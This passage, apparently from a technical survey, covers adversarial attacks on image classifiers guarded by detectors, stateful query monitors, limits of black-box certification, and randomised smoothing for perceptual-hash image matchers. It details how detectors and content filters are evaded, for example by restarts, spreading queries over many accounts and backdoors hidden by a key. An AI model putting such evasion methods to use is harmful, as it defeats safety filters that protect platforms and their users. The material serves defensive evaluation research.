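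Of the three attackers, the one without the trained detector is most like someone facing a hidden detector. In a test of the extra-label defence, this attacker trained a substitute on separate data, attacked it, and then tried the resulting images on the real system. The images worked 98% of the time, at a mean distance of 5.3, compared with 5.1 when neither system had the defence. Hiding the weights more than doubled the distance needed, which was 2.26 for an attacker who had them.

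### Four more detectors in 2021

Bryniarski and colleagues applied their two methods to four newer detectors that nobody had yet broken. An attack counted as successful if the classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong label and the detector accepted the image. They set each detector's threshold to reject either 5% or 50% of clean images. The 50% setting is far too strict for practical use, but it tests whether tightening the threshold could stop the attacks.

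| Detector | Success reported by its designers | Success at 5% false positives | Success at 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 93% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 44.1% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 93.1% | 76.6% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 98.8% | 54% |

The last two columns give results for the better of the two methods, with changes of up to 0.01 in the l-infinity norm. At the more usual limit of about 8/255, attacks on all four detectors succeeded every time at the 5% setting. These attacks give upper bounds on the radius for particular images, which the audit of published error rates does not.

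The steganalysis result is less direct than the others. Bryniarski and colleagues rewrote that detector and replaced its final stage with a small neural network, so they tested its underlying idea more than the published system. For two of the other three detectors, the original designers confirmed that the altered images got past them.

Neither the orthogonal attack nor the simpler selective attack was always better. Against Dense Layer Analysis at the 5% setting, the orthogonal attack succeeded on 37.4% of images and the selective attack on 83%. This gap suggests that an evaluator should at least run both, and Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their attack to new detectors without adapting it.

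### Detectors retrained on the attacks that beat them

One response is to train the detector on the attacks that get past it. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, did this with a method called RADAR. They left the classifier unchanged, generated altered images with the orthogonal attack, trained the detector to flag them, and repeated this as the detector improved. They used six detector architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of house-number photographs, and 50 classes from ImageNet, with changes of up to 16/255 in the l-infinity norm.

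Before retraining, the detectors were almost perfect against an attack that ignored them, but the orthogonal attack succeeded on an average of 84% of CIFAR-10 images and 98% of images in the other two sets, at a false-positive rate of 5%. After retraining, the orthogonal attack's average success rate fell to 1% on CIFAR-10 and zero on the others. This is a large improvement against the attacks tested, but there are good reasons to doubt that the new rates are close to the worst case.

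One reason is that the test attacks were the orthogonal attack from training, its selective sibling, and the ordinary attack that ignores the detector. Another is that the orthogonal attack's success rate generally fell as the permitted size of the change grew. The rate was at most 5% for any detector at 16/255, but reached 17% over all the sizes that Lapid and colleagues tried. True worst-case success cannot fall as the permitted size grows, so the attack must have missed failures at the larger sizes. It probably tends to use most of the permitted change, and the detectors had learned to recognise changes of about that size.

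Lapid and colleagues also found that, after retraining, the attacker's loss levelled off at a high value after a few steps. They take this as evidence of resilience. The same thing would happen if retraining had merely left the detector's score without a useful gradient, and an attack that doesn't use gradients might then do better.

Their comparison with other detectors lists robust accuracies of 99.1% to 99.9% for RADAR. These figures seem to be the share of attacks that failed. They cannot be robust accuracy in the sense used here, because no classifier in the paper labels more than 95% of clean images correctly.

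### Attackers who see only decisions

Some attacks need only the system's final answer, without access to gradients, so they work on hidden detectors. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Conformal Novelty Detection* (Zhang, Pournaderi and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. Boundary Attack takes a random walk that gradually approaches the original input while the answer stays wrong. HopSkipJump needs fewer queries because it estimates the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary.

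Both attacks start from an input that already succeeds but is far from the original, such as a genuine photograph of something else. HopSkipJump then repeatedly finds the boundary by binary search, estimates the boundary's direction from nearby queries, and steps in that direction, as *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) summarises it. Against a system with a detector, the attacker always has an accepted error, so the attack gives a valid upper bound on the robustness radius whenever it stops.

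The tightness of the bound depends on the number of queries. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues ran HopSkipJump on the same ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, with no detector, and it reached a mean l2 distance of 3.42 after 1,000 queries, 1.43 after 2,000 and 0.41 after 5,000. An evaluator who stopped at 1,000 queries would have overestimated the mean distance needed to fool the classifier by a factor of at least eight.

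The binary search can also fail because it assumes that the answer changes only once between the original input and the starting point, and a detector can easily make it change several times. Suppose the attacker in the plane starts at (40, 2), an accepted error, and searches along the straight line to the origin. The line crosses the disc, so it contains accepted errors at distances of about 1.22 to 1.37 from the origin. The search first tries the midpoint, (20, 1). The detector rejects it, so the search discards the half of the line nearer the origin, including the disc, and ends up back at (40, 2).

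The attack can then follow the detector's boundary down to (1, 2), where it stops at a distance of 2.24 from the origin. Queries spaced 0.15 apart along the original line would have found the disc, and about 15 of them would cover that distance. But the attacker doesn't know which line to check or how narrow the pockets are.

### Detectors that remember earlier queries

Boundary-following attacks send many similar inputs, which ordinary users rarely do. A stateful detector records past queries and checks whether a new one is too similar to them or continues a suspicious pattern. If so, some systems reject the query, and others return a misleading label so that the attacker cannot tell that the attack was detected.

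With such a detector, whether the system accepts an input also depends on its history, so a radius with detection must be stated for a given memory. If the memory is empty and the detector checks nothing else, it accepts any first query, and the radius with detection equals the classifier's own radius. Memory makes the nearest error harder to find by querying without changing its distance from the original image. An attacker who has prepared a suitable image elsewhere, for example with a leaked copy of the classifier, needs to submit it only once.

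The practical limit on an attacker depends on the number of queries and accounts and how long the system stores past queries, as well as on distance. If the system stores queries separately for each account, an attacker can spread an attack over many accounts. Pooling the stored queries prevents this but requires more storage and more comparisons.

### Attacks and defences that adapt to each other

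Tsingenopoulos and colleagues studied how attackers and defenders adapt to each other. Their defence converts each query into a list of numbers so that similar images end up close together. If a query falls within some distance of the last suspicious one, the system returns the second most likely label. The defender can adjust that distance. The attacker can adjust settings such as the step size and, against the strongest defences, can also disguise queries with transformations that should not change the label. Both use reinforcement learning, trying settings and keeping those that earn a higher reward.

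They tested HopSkipJump and a second label-only attack, BAGS, which searches by random sampling. The table gives mean l2 distances after 5,000 queries for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. The attacks started at an average distance of 20.01 from the original image and succeeded if they got within 3 of it.

| Attack and defence | BAGS distance | BAGS success | HopSkipJump distance | HopSkipJump success |
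|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default attack, no defence | 7.26 | 5% | 0.41 | 100% |
| Adaptive attack, no defence | 0.49 | 100% | 0.39 | 100% |
| Default attack, fixed defence | 15.20 | 0% | 10.33 | 7% |
| Adaptive attack, fixed defence | 1.77 | 93% | 2.12 | 85% |
| Default attack, adaptive defence | 20.00 | 0% | 15.56 | 0% |
| Adaptive attack on the trained defence | 4.52 | 30% | 10.69 | 2% |
| Both adapting, best case for the attacker | 9.80 | 5% | 7.55 | 23% |
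| Both adapting, best case for the defender | 19.85 | 0% | 13.08 | 1% |

Even without a defence, adapting the attack cut the BAGS distance by a factor of about 15. Against the fixed defence, it raised HopSkipJump's success from 7% to 85%.

The adaptive defence held up much better than the fixed one, and its accuracy on legitimate queries stayed within about 0.3 percentage points of the original 91.69%. But the last two rows describe the same set-up, and HopSkipJump's success rate is 23% in one and 1% in the other, so a single training run is a poor predictor of the outcome.

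The classifier is the same in every row of the table, and the first row shows that it has errors at a mean distance of 0.41 or less. The defence keeps an attacker with 5,000 queries from finding these errors, so none of the large distances is a worst-case radius. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that defences of this kind protect only against query-based attacks.

### Resets, restarts and accounts

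A stateful detector cannot keep every query forever, so a persistent attacker can wait until it clears its memory. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues tested three stateful detectors whose designers had reported that an earlier adaptive attack never succeeded. They measured success at several l-infinity perturbation sizes and restarted the attack repeatedly, assuming the memory had been cleared between restarts. Their attackers could see the classifier's scores, which a label-only service does not reveal.

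A standard attack defeated one detector, GWAD, on 63.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a limit of 0.01 and on more than 99% at 0.05. Against a second detector, QPA, the attack's success depended mostly on the norm. It succeeded on 1% of images under the l2 limits tested and on 32.5% under an l-infinity limit of 0.05. QPA's designers had tested their detector almost entirely with l2 attacks.

The third, AdvQDet, usually flags an attack by its third query. Ali and colleagues designed an attack that makes successive queries look less alike and uses 700 queries per run. The table gives the cumulative share of 200 ImageNet images on which the attack succeeded, with and without an added defence that randomly crops each incoming image.

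| Restarts | Size limit | AdvQDet | AdvQDet with random cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 34.5% | 20.0% |
| 9 | 0.05 | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 15 | 0.07 | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| 21 | 0.09 | 75.5% | 49.0% |

The first three rows show the effect of restarting alone, which nearly doubled the attack's success at the same size limit. In the last two rows, the limit and the number of restarts both increase, so the rows do not show how much each contributed. Cropping lowered the attack's success throughout, but a single run with 5,000 queries and some other changes raised success against the cropped version from 11% to 17% at the smallest limit.

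A standard attack also succeeded against AdvQDet on 4.5% of images, each time with its first query. Ali and colleagues attribute these failures to the classifier, and no detector that relies only on memory of earlier queries could have prevented them.

How long an attack takes depends on what the system does after flagging a query. QPA clears its memory every 24 hours, and its designers estimate that an attacker would still need 333 days on average. At their figure of 17.8 queries before the first detection, that is about 5,900 queries, which suggests they assume the attacker stops for the day once flagged. If each account had its own memory, an attacker with ten accounts would need only about 33 days. The attack by Ali and colleagues continues after a query is flagged, which works if the system only rejects that query.

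Closing the account after a flagged query would be a stronger response. In the new attack's first run, QPA flagged 2.63% of its queries and AdvQDet flagged 40.55%. If the attacker lost an account for every flagged query, one run of 700 queries would use up about 18 accounts per image against QPA and about 284 against AdvQDet.

Closing accounts is only reasonable if the detector seldom flags legitimate users. Ali and colleagues checked how often AdvQDet wrongly flagged German traffic signs as altered copies of different signs. At the stricter of two thresholds, it flagged 99.5% of 80 km/h speed limit signs and 16.41% of stop signs. At the looser one, it flagged 72.63% of the 80 km/h signs and 0.5% of the stop signs. When AdvQDet flags a query, it returns the stored label of the most similar earlier query, so a driver's camera could receive the speed limit from a different sign even without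 an attacker.

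## What an outside certifier can prove with queries alone

The query-based attacks in the previous section give upper bounds on the radius. A lower bound requires a certificate, and Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) studied when one is possible with the same access in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*. Their certifier is a third party who can send inputs to a fixed classifier and read the labels, but cannot inspect it and does not trust its provider. Whether certification is possible depends almost entirely on what the certifier already knows about the classifier.

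### One unqueried input

Suppose the certifier knows only that the system is deterministic, so that it always gives the same answer to the same input. If an attacker may change each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by at most one brightness step, there are up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, permitted images. Say the certifier queries all but one of them and finds no accepted error. The system may handle the last image correctly, or it may mislabel and accept it, and both possibilities fit every answer so far. A certificate therefore requires exhaustive search. (Randomised smoothing escapes this by changing the system.)

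A customer who has the classifier's weights can skip the images that the classifier labels correctly, but the rest are still far too many to query.

Random sampling does not solve the problem. If a random query hits a failure with probability p, finding one with 99% confidence takes about 4.6/p queries, according to a formula in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026). Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help in the worst case. If the failures are placed randomly, every answer before the first hit looks the same, and m queries succeed with probability at most m·p. Srivastava uses this result to bound the error in an estimate of average risk, but missing a rare failure matters much less for average risk than for a radius.

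A vendor could also hide failures deliberately. Srivastava shows that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, someone with a secret key can trigger unsafe behaviour that no evaluator with realistic computing power could distinguish from safe behaviour.

### What counts as certification

Ashtiani and colleagues therefore assume that the classifier belongs to a known class, such as all classifiers that divide the plane with a straight line. The certifier wants to estimate the robust loss, which is 1 minus the robust accuracy, for a stated set of permitted perturbations. A class is certifiable if one algorithm can do this for every classifier in it and every distribution of inputs, to any chosen accuracy and confidence, with a number of samples and queries fixed in advance. (The printed definition supplies only unlabelled inputs, but the certifier also needs their correct labels to recognise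 errors.)

Robust loss is an average over inputs, not a radius, but the algorithms decide for each sampled input whether any permitted perturbation changes its label. Each decision bounds that input's radius.

The number of queries needed for each input is a bigger obstacle than the number of inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one, 738 random inputs are enough for an estimate within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence.

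### Half-spaces and their corners

A half-space classifier in the plane labels each point by which side of a straight line it is on. If an attacker may change an input x by up to 1 in the l1 norm, the permitted inputs form a diamond around x, with corners one unit to the left, right, top and bottom. The certifier queries x and the four corners. If all five have the same label, the whole diamond has it, because a region on one side of a straight line contains every point between any two of its points. If a corner's label differs from x's, that corner is an adversarial example.

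For example, suppose the classifier answers "yes" where x₁ + 2x₂ is at least 1.5, and the clean input is (0, 0). At the corners of a diamond of size 1, x₁ + 2x₂ equals 1, −1, 2 and −2, so only the top corner gets a "yes", and the radius is at most 1. Repeating the test with diamonds of other sizes narrows the radius to its exact value of 0.75. For 738 inputs, the test at a single size takes 3,690 queries.

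The five points form a witness set. Ashtiani and colleagues define a witness set for x as a list of points whose labels determine, for every classifier in the class, whether some permitted perturbation changes the label of x. A class with finite witness sets is certifiable. They find such sets by listing the parts of the permitted region that some classifier in the class can separate from x. If only finitely many of these parts are minimal, meaning that they contain no smaller part on the list, querying x and one point from each minimal part is enough. For half-spaces and the diamond, the minimal parts are the corners.

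With the l2 norm, the permitted region is a disc, which has no corners. A line can cut off a sliver of the disc between any two queried points on its edge without including either point. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that no deterministic certifier succeeds in this case, even if it chooses its queries one at a time.

Their proof puts all the data at the origin, so the robust loss is either 0 or 1. Each line ax₁ + bx₂ + 1 = 0 corresponds to a pair (a, b), and the line cuts through the unit disc if a² + b² is above 1. Each answer to a query removes the pairs on one side of a straight line. An opponent who has not yet settled on a classifier can always answer so that the remaining pairs include part of the circle a² + b² = 1. When the certifier gives its verdict, pairs remain both inside and outside the circle, and the opponent picks one that makes the verdict wrong. They leave certifiers that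 use randomness to future work.

### Tolerance

The certifier fails in this proof because the line may pass arbitrarily close to the edge of the disc. Tolerant certification allows for such close cases by using two perturbation sizes instead of one. The estimate only has to lie between the robust loss at the smaller size and the robust loss at the larger size, to within the chosen accuracy.

Suppose the two perturbation sizes are 1 and 1.1 in the l2 norm. A regular octagon fits between the circles of those radii around x, so the certifier queries x and the eight vertices. If all nine points have the same label, no perturbation of size up to 1 changes the label of x, and the robustness radius is at least 1. If a vertex has a different label, it is an adversarial example within 1.1 of x, and the radius is at most 1.1. Reducing the gap between the two sizes to 1% takes 23 vertices, and reducing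 it to 0.1% takes 71.

These numbers are small because the example is in the plane. In 3,072 dimensions, a shape that fits between balls of radius 1 and 1.1 needs more than 10⁵⁰⁰ vertices, because each vertex covers only directions close to its own. Half-spaces require fewer queries. The certifier can locate the flat boundary with about one binary search per dimension and calculate the distance to it, but only because it already knows that the boundary is flat.

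### A class that resists tolerance

Another class consists of the classifiers that give label 1 to a single point p of the plane and label 0 to every other point. This class is simpler than the half-spaces by VC-dimension, a standard measure of how varied a class is (1 compared with 3), but Ashtiani and colleagues show that it is not even tolerantly certifiable.

Suppose the clean input is the origin, with correct label 0, and every query so far has returned 0. The system could still err at a single unqueried point p. If p is at distance 0.5, the system fails within the smaller size, but if p is at distance 5, the system withstands the larger. Tolerance does not help, because p need not be near the edge of the region. Random queries do not help because the chance of hitting a single point in the plane is zero.

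A detector that rejects every misclassified input except p creates the same problem. Real detectors may have wider gaps, like the small disc in the previous section, but a certifier who can't rely on a minimum width still has this problem.

### What the customer would have to know about the detector

The positive results require the customer to know something about the shape of the region that the hidden detector accepts. Suppose the vendor discloses that the detector accepts an input if a weighted sum of its pixel values is below a threshold, but keeps the weights secret. The accepted region is then a half-space, and the customer can estimate its boundary by binary search. A customer who also has the classifier's weights could move this boundary outwards slightly to cover the estimation error, then add it to the mixed-integer program from the section on exact radii. This would give a valid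 lower bound on the radius with detection.

Knowing a Lipschitz constant for the detector's score would also help the certifier. Suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 upwards, the clean input is 0, and the classifier errs from 1 onwards. The detector rejects scores above 2, and its score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. If the API returns a score of 3 at the point 2, the detector must reject everything between 1.5 and 2.5. If it also returns 2.6 at the point 1.25, the detector must reject everything between 0.95 and 1.55. Together, these two queries prove that the detector accepts no errors below 2.5. For photographs, though, the number of queries needed to cover a region this way grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

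Queries can refute a claimed Lipschitz constant, if two scores differ by more than it allows, but they cannot confirm it. They can also refute but not confirm a claim that the detector is linear, so the customer needs other evidence, as with Counter-Attack. The detector must also stay fixed while the certifier works, so it cannot remember earlier queries and the vendor cannot adjust the threshold.

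### Attacks that come with a guarantee

An attack tries to prove the opposite, that a failure exists, but ordinary attacks are not guaranteed to find one. Ashtiani and colleagues consider a perfect attacker, who finds an adversarial example for every input that has one. If such an attacker uses a list of queries fixed in advance, that list is a witness set, so a failed attack would certify that the input has no adversarial example. No such attacker can exist for the single-point class.

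Other guarantees are more limited. The method in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (2023) finds a noise distribution and proves a lower bound on the probability that a random draw from it fools the target. *Certifying Adversarial Robustness of Quantum Classifiers under Known-Readout Query Access* (2026) derives an upper bound on the robustness of quantum classifiers from query statistics and knowledge of the final measurement, without running an attack.

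Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, claim a guarantee for ordinary neural networks. Their method looks for an adversarial example within l-infinity distance ε of a clean image x, as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 images from a held-out set, keep the 299 nearest to x, and query the target's labels for these and for x.
2. Train a small substitute network to give every queried image the target's label, with its top score ahead of the next by more than some margin 2c.
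3. Use the substitute's gradients to find an image z in the search region that the substitute mislabels.
4. Query the target with z. If it gives the same wrong label, stop. Otherwise, add z and the target's label to the training set, shrink the search region and return to step 2.

The new search region contains the images that are within ε of x and within td of the latest candidate, where d is the distance between the last two candidates (x counts as the first candidate). The factor t is slightly below 1, so the n-th candidate is at most tⁿ⁻¹ε from the one before.

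The proof relies on this shrinking. Suppose none of the substitute's scores can change by more than L per unit of distance. Once tⁿ⁻¹ε falls below c/L, no score can change by as much as c between one candidate and the next, so the substitute must give both the same label. The substitute mislabels the latest candidate, so it must also mislabel the earlier one. It copied that earlier label from the target, so the target had already mislabelled the earlier candidate.

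### The assumption behind the guarantee

The guarantee assumes that step 3 succeeds in every round. If the target is robust within ε, it has no adversarial example to find, so this assumption should fail. It must eventually do so, because the target labels every candidate correctly and, by the argument above, a late enough substitute has no adversarial example left in the search region.

The procedure can also fail when the target is not robust. Suppose the inputs run from −1 to 1, the clean input is 0, ε is 1, and the target errs only at −0.9 and below. The first substitute errs at 0.8, where the target is correct. With t = 0.99, the next search covers only 0.008 to 1. The target makes no errors in that range, so a substitute that copies it well makes none there either, and the run ends without an answer.

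Chistyakova and Pautov call the assumption practically verifiable. One can check whether each substitute was fooled during a run, but not beforehand, and they list weakening the assumption as future work. The lemma guarantees that the method will either find an adversarial example or reach a substitute that it cannot fool. The second outcome gives no bound on the radius.

The guarantee probably had little to do with the experimental results either. With the experiments' values of ε = 0.125 and t = 0.99, and illustrative values of c = 0.1 and L = 10, it takes effect after about 250 rounds. The usual budget was 500 queries, and the first step uses 300 of them. In practice the method generates ten candidates per round, so if it queries them all, the remaining 200 queries last about 20 rounds. The distance limit would then have shrunk by less than a fifth.

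### What the experiments found

Chistyakova and Pautov attacked ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B, using 100 correctly classified images per setting. Their method found an adversarial example for every image, whether the target returned scores or only labels. The table gives the label-only results. GeoDA is an earlier attack that treats the decision boundary as nearly flat close to the image.

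| Images and target | Mean queries | l-infinity distance | GeoDA's l-infinity distance | l2 distance | Best l2 distance of any other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 488 | 0.153 | 0.180 | 35.1 | 48.0 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 489 | 0.165 | 0.190 | 49.3 | 34.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 291 | 0.061 | 0.071 | 2.68 | 2.70 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B | 490 | 0.070 | 0.071 | 21.6 | 17.7 |

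The method had the smallest mean l-infinity distance in every setting, though its lead over GeoDA in the last row is negligible. In the l2 norm, two attacks designed for transformers achieved smaller distances on ViT-B, but the one whose figures appear in the table failed on 25% of the ImageNet images and 4% of the CIFAR-10 images.

Some of the numbers do not fit the stated settings. The mean l-infinity distances on ImageNet exceed 0.125, the stated radius of the initial search region. The paper may use two different scales, because it also reports distances of 0.25 for a rival attack with a stated limit of 32/255, or about 0.125. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the whole budget was 300 queries, which the initial training set alone would have used up.

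These distances are probably also loose upper bounds, because HopSkipJump found much closer adversarial examples on a different CIFAR-10 network in the previous section once it had thousands of queries.

None of the targets had a detector. To attack a system with one, an evaluator could treat "rejected" as a correct answer, so that only an accepted error counts as success. The lemma would still apply, since it assumes nothing about the target. Step 3 would be difficult if the detector rejected nearly every misclassified image. The substitute's training data would then contain few or no accepted errors, and a well-trained substitute might have none for the attack to find.

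### How many queries an attack needs

Lower bounds on the number of queries show how much protection a system gets from hiding its weights. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, consider an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows the task and the training algorithm but not the training data. After q yes-or-no queries, the attacker commits to one strategy for altering inputs. The query complexity is the smallest q that lets the attacker, with probability 0.99, cause at least half as many errors as an attacker who knows the classifier exactly.

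The main bound comes from counting. With q yes-or-no answers, the attacker can choose among at most 2^q strategies. Suppose that no single strategy works on more than one in a thousand of the classifiers that training might produce. Nine answers allow 512 strategies, which cover at most about half of those classifiers, so the attacker needs at least ten queries to cover them all.

The bound can be much higher if distant parts of the decision boundary are unrelated. Głuch and Urbanke study a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, on points from two parallel line segments. An attacker who wants to find nearly all the possible errors needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples, because each answer gives information only about the nearby boundary. If the classifier for the same task is a straight line, the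 attacker can approximately recover it with two binary searches, however much training data there was.

"Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks" considers a task with two concentric spheres in d dimensions. It proves a lower bound, proportional to d, on the number of queries an attacker needs when the classifier's errors form a single cap on a sphere. Extending this bound to the quadratic neural networks the paper studies, whose decision boundaries are ellipsoids, relies partly on conjecture. Its authors expect about d² queries to be enough to attack those networks.

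Another of their results gives a query bound that grows only logarithmically with accuracy. Suppose half of all inputs are vulnerable, and training mislabels any particular input near the data with probability at most one in a million. The bound is then 18 queries, and it rises to 28 if that probability is at most one in a billion. Either limit would barely constrain an attacker with an ordinary API account.

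Ashtiani and colleagues instead connect queries with training data. Under some conditions on the class of classifiers, if a perfect attacker needs only a constant number of queries per input, then learning a robust classifier takes little more data than learning an ordinary one. Such an attacker therefore cannot exist where robust learning needs far more data. For language models, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) argue in *Bits Leaked per Query* that the number of queries an attack needs is inversely proportional to how much information each reply reveals about the attack's success.

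All these bounds apply to attackers who have to learn about the system by querying it. They do not limit an attacker with a leaked copy, so a high query complexity does not increase the radius.

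## Certifying an image-matching system with Gaussian noise

Queries alone cannot prove a lower bound on the radius of an arbitrary hidden system, because a single unqueried input might break it. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by replacing the system with a new one. The operator adds random noise to many copies of each input, sends the copies to the original system and takes the majority answer. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the software that online platforms use to recognise copies of known images.

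### Matching images by their hashes

A perceptual hash converts an image into a short code, and images that look alike get similar codes. A platform stores the code of a reference image r, computes the code of each uploaded image q, and reports a match if the two codes are similar enough. In their tests, Sun and colleagues counted two images as a match if at most 20% of the bits in their codes differed. Platforms use such matchers for tasks such as finding re-uploads of banned images and enforcing copyright.

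The matcher works like a safety filter that flags known images. An attacker starts with an image that matches the reference and alters it until it no longer matches, ideally without spoiling it for human viewers. The robustness radius of a matching image is the size of the smallest change that stops it from matching. The collision rate, the share of unrelated image pairs that match, corresponds to the false-positive rate.

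The test images were 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. At an l2 distance of 40, which is about 11 brightness steps per colour value, white-box attacks evaded six of the eight original hashes on every image. They evaded the other two on 83% and 85% of images.

### Hardening and voting

The defence, DualShield, has two parts. The first, hardening, happens before the owner publishes an image. An optimiser makes small changes to the image so that ordinary variants of it match with more confidence, while unrelated images still don't match. It takes 200 gradient steps and may change each colour value by up to 16/255. The owner then publishes the hardened image, which also becomes the reference.

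The second part is the vote. For each upload, the platform adds independent Gaussian noise to the reference and the upload, compares their hashes, and repeats this with fresh noise. The noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.10, or about 25 brightness steps. The smoothed matcher returns whichever answer, match or non-match, is more probable under the noise.

Hardening requires the hash's gradients, but the vote and its certificate need only the service's answers, match or non-match. (Sun and colleagues call the certificate "query-only", meaning that the attacker changes only the uploaded image.) A customer of a hidden matching service could therefore submit many noisy copies of an image and count the answers. The customer could not add noise to the vendor's stored reference, but the proof doesn't require that. It only requires the service to stay fixed throughout, which rules out a stateful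 detector. Such a detector might also mistake thousands of noisy copies of one image for an attack.

### Deriving the certified radius

Let p be the probability that the original matcher answers "match" when the operator adds noise to the upload q. If an attacker changes q by δ, the noisy uploads are centred on q + δ instead of q. The certificate must guarantee that "match" is still the majority answer for these uploads, however the matcher works internally.

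At any noisy image u, the probability density after the attack divided by the density before it is

exp( δ·(u − q)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ),

where ‖δ‖ is the l2 size of the change. This likelihood ratio depends only on how far u lies from q in the direction of the attack. Images on the far side of q, away from the attack, have the lowest ratios and lose the most probability.

The worst case is a matcher that returns "match" only on the images with the lowest ratios, up to a total probability of p. These images form a half-space that ends at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from q in the direction of the attack. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Any other set with probability p replaces part of the half-space with an equally probable part outside it. Every image outside has a higher ratio, so this exchange can only raise the probability of a match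 after the attack. This argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

After the attack, the edge of the half-space is closer to the centre of the noise by ‖δ‖. The probability of a match is therefore at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

which exceeds ½ as long as ‖δ‖ is below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

For example, R is 0.128 when σ = 0.10 and p = 0.9. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this bound in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Earlier proofs gave smaller radii for the same p.

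R is the largest radius that can be proved from p alone. The half-space is itself a possible matcher with exactly the observed p, and its smoothed version loses the majority once the attack exceeds R. A particular smoothed system may well have a larger radius, but proving that would take more information than its vote shares at one point.

### The certificate covers the smoothed system only

Suppose the original matcher fails only on a thin slab of images, 0.01σ thick, right next to the upload. The noisy image lands in the slab less than 0.4% of the time, so p is above 0.996. The smoothed matcher then has a certified radius of about 2.65σ, while the original matcher's radius is practically zero. A platform that certifies the smoothed matcher but keeps running the original one has no guarantee.

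The deployed system must also take enough votes, because an attacker may be able to make the vote almost even just inside the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues use a prediction procedure that abstains unless one answer clearly leads, and they point out that such an attacker could make it abstain often. If the platform lets an upload through whenever the vote is unclear, the attacker can evade the image matcher within the certified radius. The platform can prevent this by treating unclear votes as matches or by sending those uploads to a human reviewer.

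### How the number of samples limits the radius

The operator has to estimate p by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use a small first sample to guess the winning answer and a larger, independent one to compute a lower confidence bound on its probability. This bound replaces p in the formula.

Even if all n answers in the larger sample agree, the lower bound on that answer's probability stays below 1. At 99.9% confidence the bound is 0.001^(1/n), because any lower probability would produce n identical answers less than 0.1% of the time. With 100,000 unanimous answers, the bound is about 0.99993 and the certified radius is about 3.81σ. A matcher that always answered "match" would get the same certificate, although its true radius is infinite.

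Taking more samples increases the radius very little. A radius of 4σ requires about 218,000 unanimous answers (Cohen and colleagues give a rounder figure of 100,000), and 5σ requires about 24 million. The operator can instead increase σ, but the original system must then process noisier images. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, accuracy on clean images was 67% at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.00.

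### The certified radii of eight hashes

Sun and colleagues computed certificates for 300 matching pairs per hash, with 5,000 samples per pair and 99.9% confidence. The table gives the mean certified radii for the vote alone and for the vote with hardening. The last three columns describe the system with both the vote and hardening. An attack at distance 180 succeeds if it evades the match. The crop removes a tenth of each side.

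| Hash | Radius, vote only | Radius, both parts | White-box success at 180 | Copies missed after a slight crop | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 0.1685 | 0.2987 | 60.0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| DINOHash | 0.2688 | 0.2993 | 39.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| HybridHash | 0.2773 | 0.2993 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 0.30% |
| SSCD | 0.2151 | 0.2993 | 10.0% | 79.3% | 0% |
| SimDINO | 0.2182 | 0.2993 | 98.3% | 22.9% | 0% |
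| ViT2Hash | 0.2655 | 0.2993 | 35.7% | 12.2% | 0% |
| C-PDNA | 0.2993 | 0.2993 | 0% | 1.3% | 5.65% |
| C-PDQ | 0.2993 | 0.2993 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Seven of the eight hashes have the same radius because 0.2993 is the most that 5,000 samples can certify at σ = 0.10. Nearly every pair must have received 5,000 identical answers. This radius therefore depends more on the number of samples than on the hashes. With 100,000 samples, the limit would have been 0.381.

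C-PDQ matched all 2,000 unrelated pairs, so its radius is uninformative, like that of the safety filter that flags every input. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of the underlying hash.

The certified radius, an l2 distance of 0.3, is also tiny. It is equivalent to changing 5,852 of the 786,432 colour values (less than 1%) by one brightness step. Changing every value by one step gives a distance of about 3.5. The certificate therefore covers only changes far smaller than most attackers would need.

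Attacks at much larger distances also succeeded less often. Averaged over distances of 40, 90 and 180, white-box success fell from 98.6% to 43.8% with the vote alone and to 11.8% with both parts (0.09% at distance 40). But the smallest distance tested is more than 130 times the certified radius, and nothing is proven between the two. The attack as described also doesn't seem to average over the defender's noise, which is how Carlini and Wagner beat a randomised detector in 2017, so a stronger attack might do considerably better.

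Black-box attacks could make at most 1,500 queries and used the similarity score each query returned. Their success rate fell from 20.6% to 1.3%. Hardening seems to account for most of this drop, since the vote alone reduced the rate only to 18.0%.

### What the defence costs

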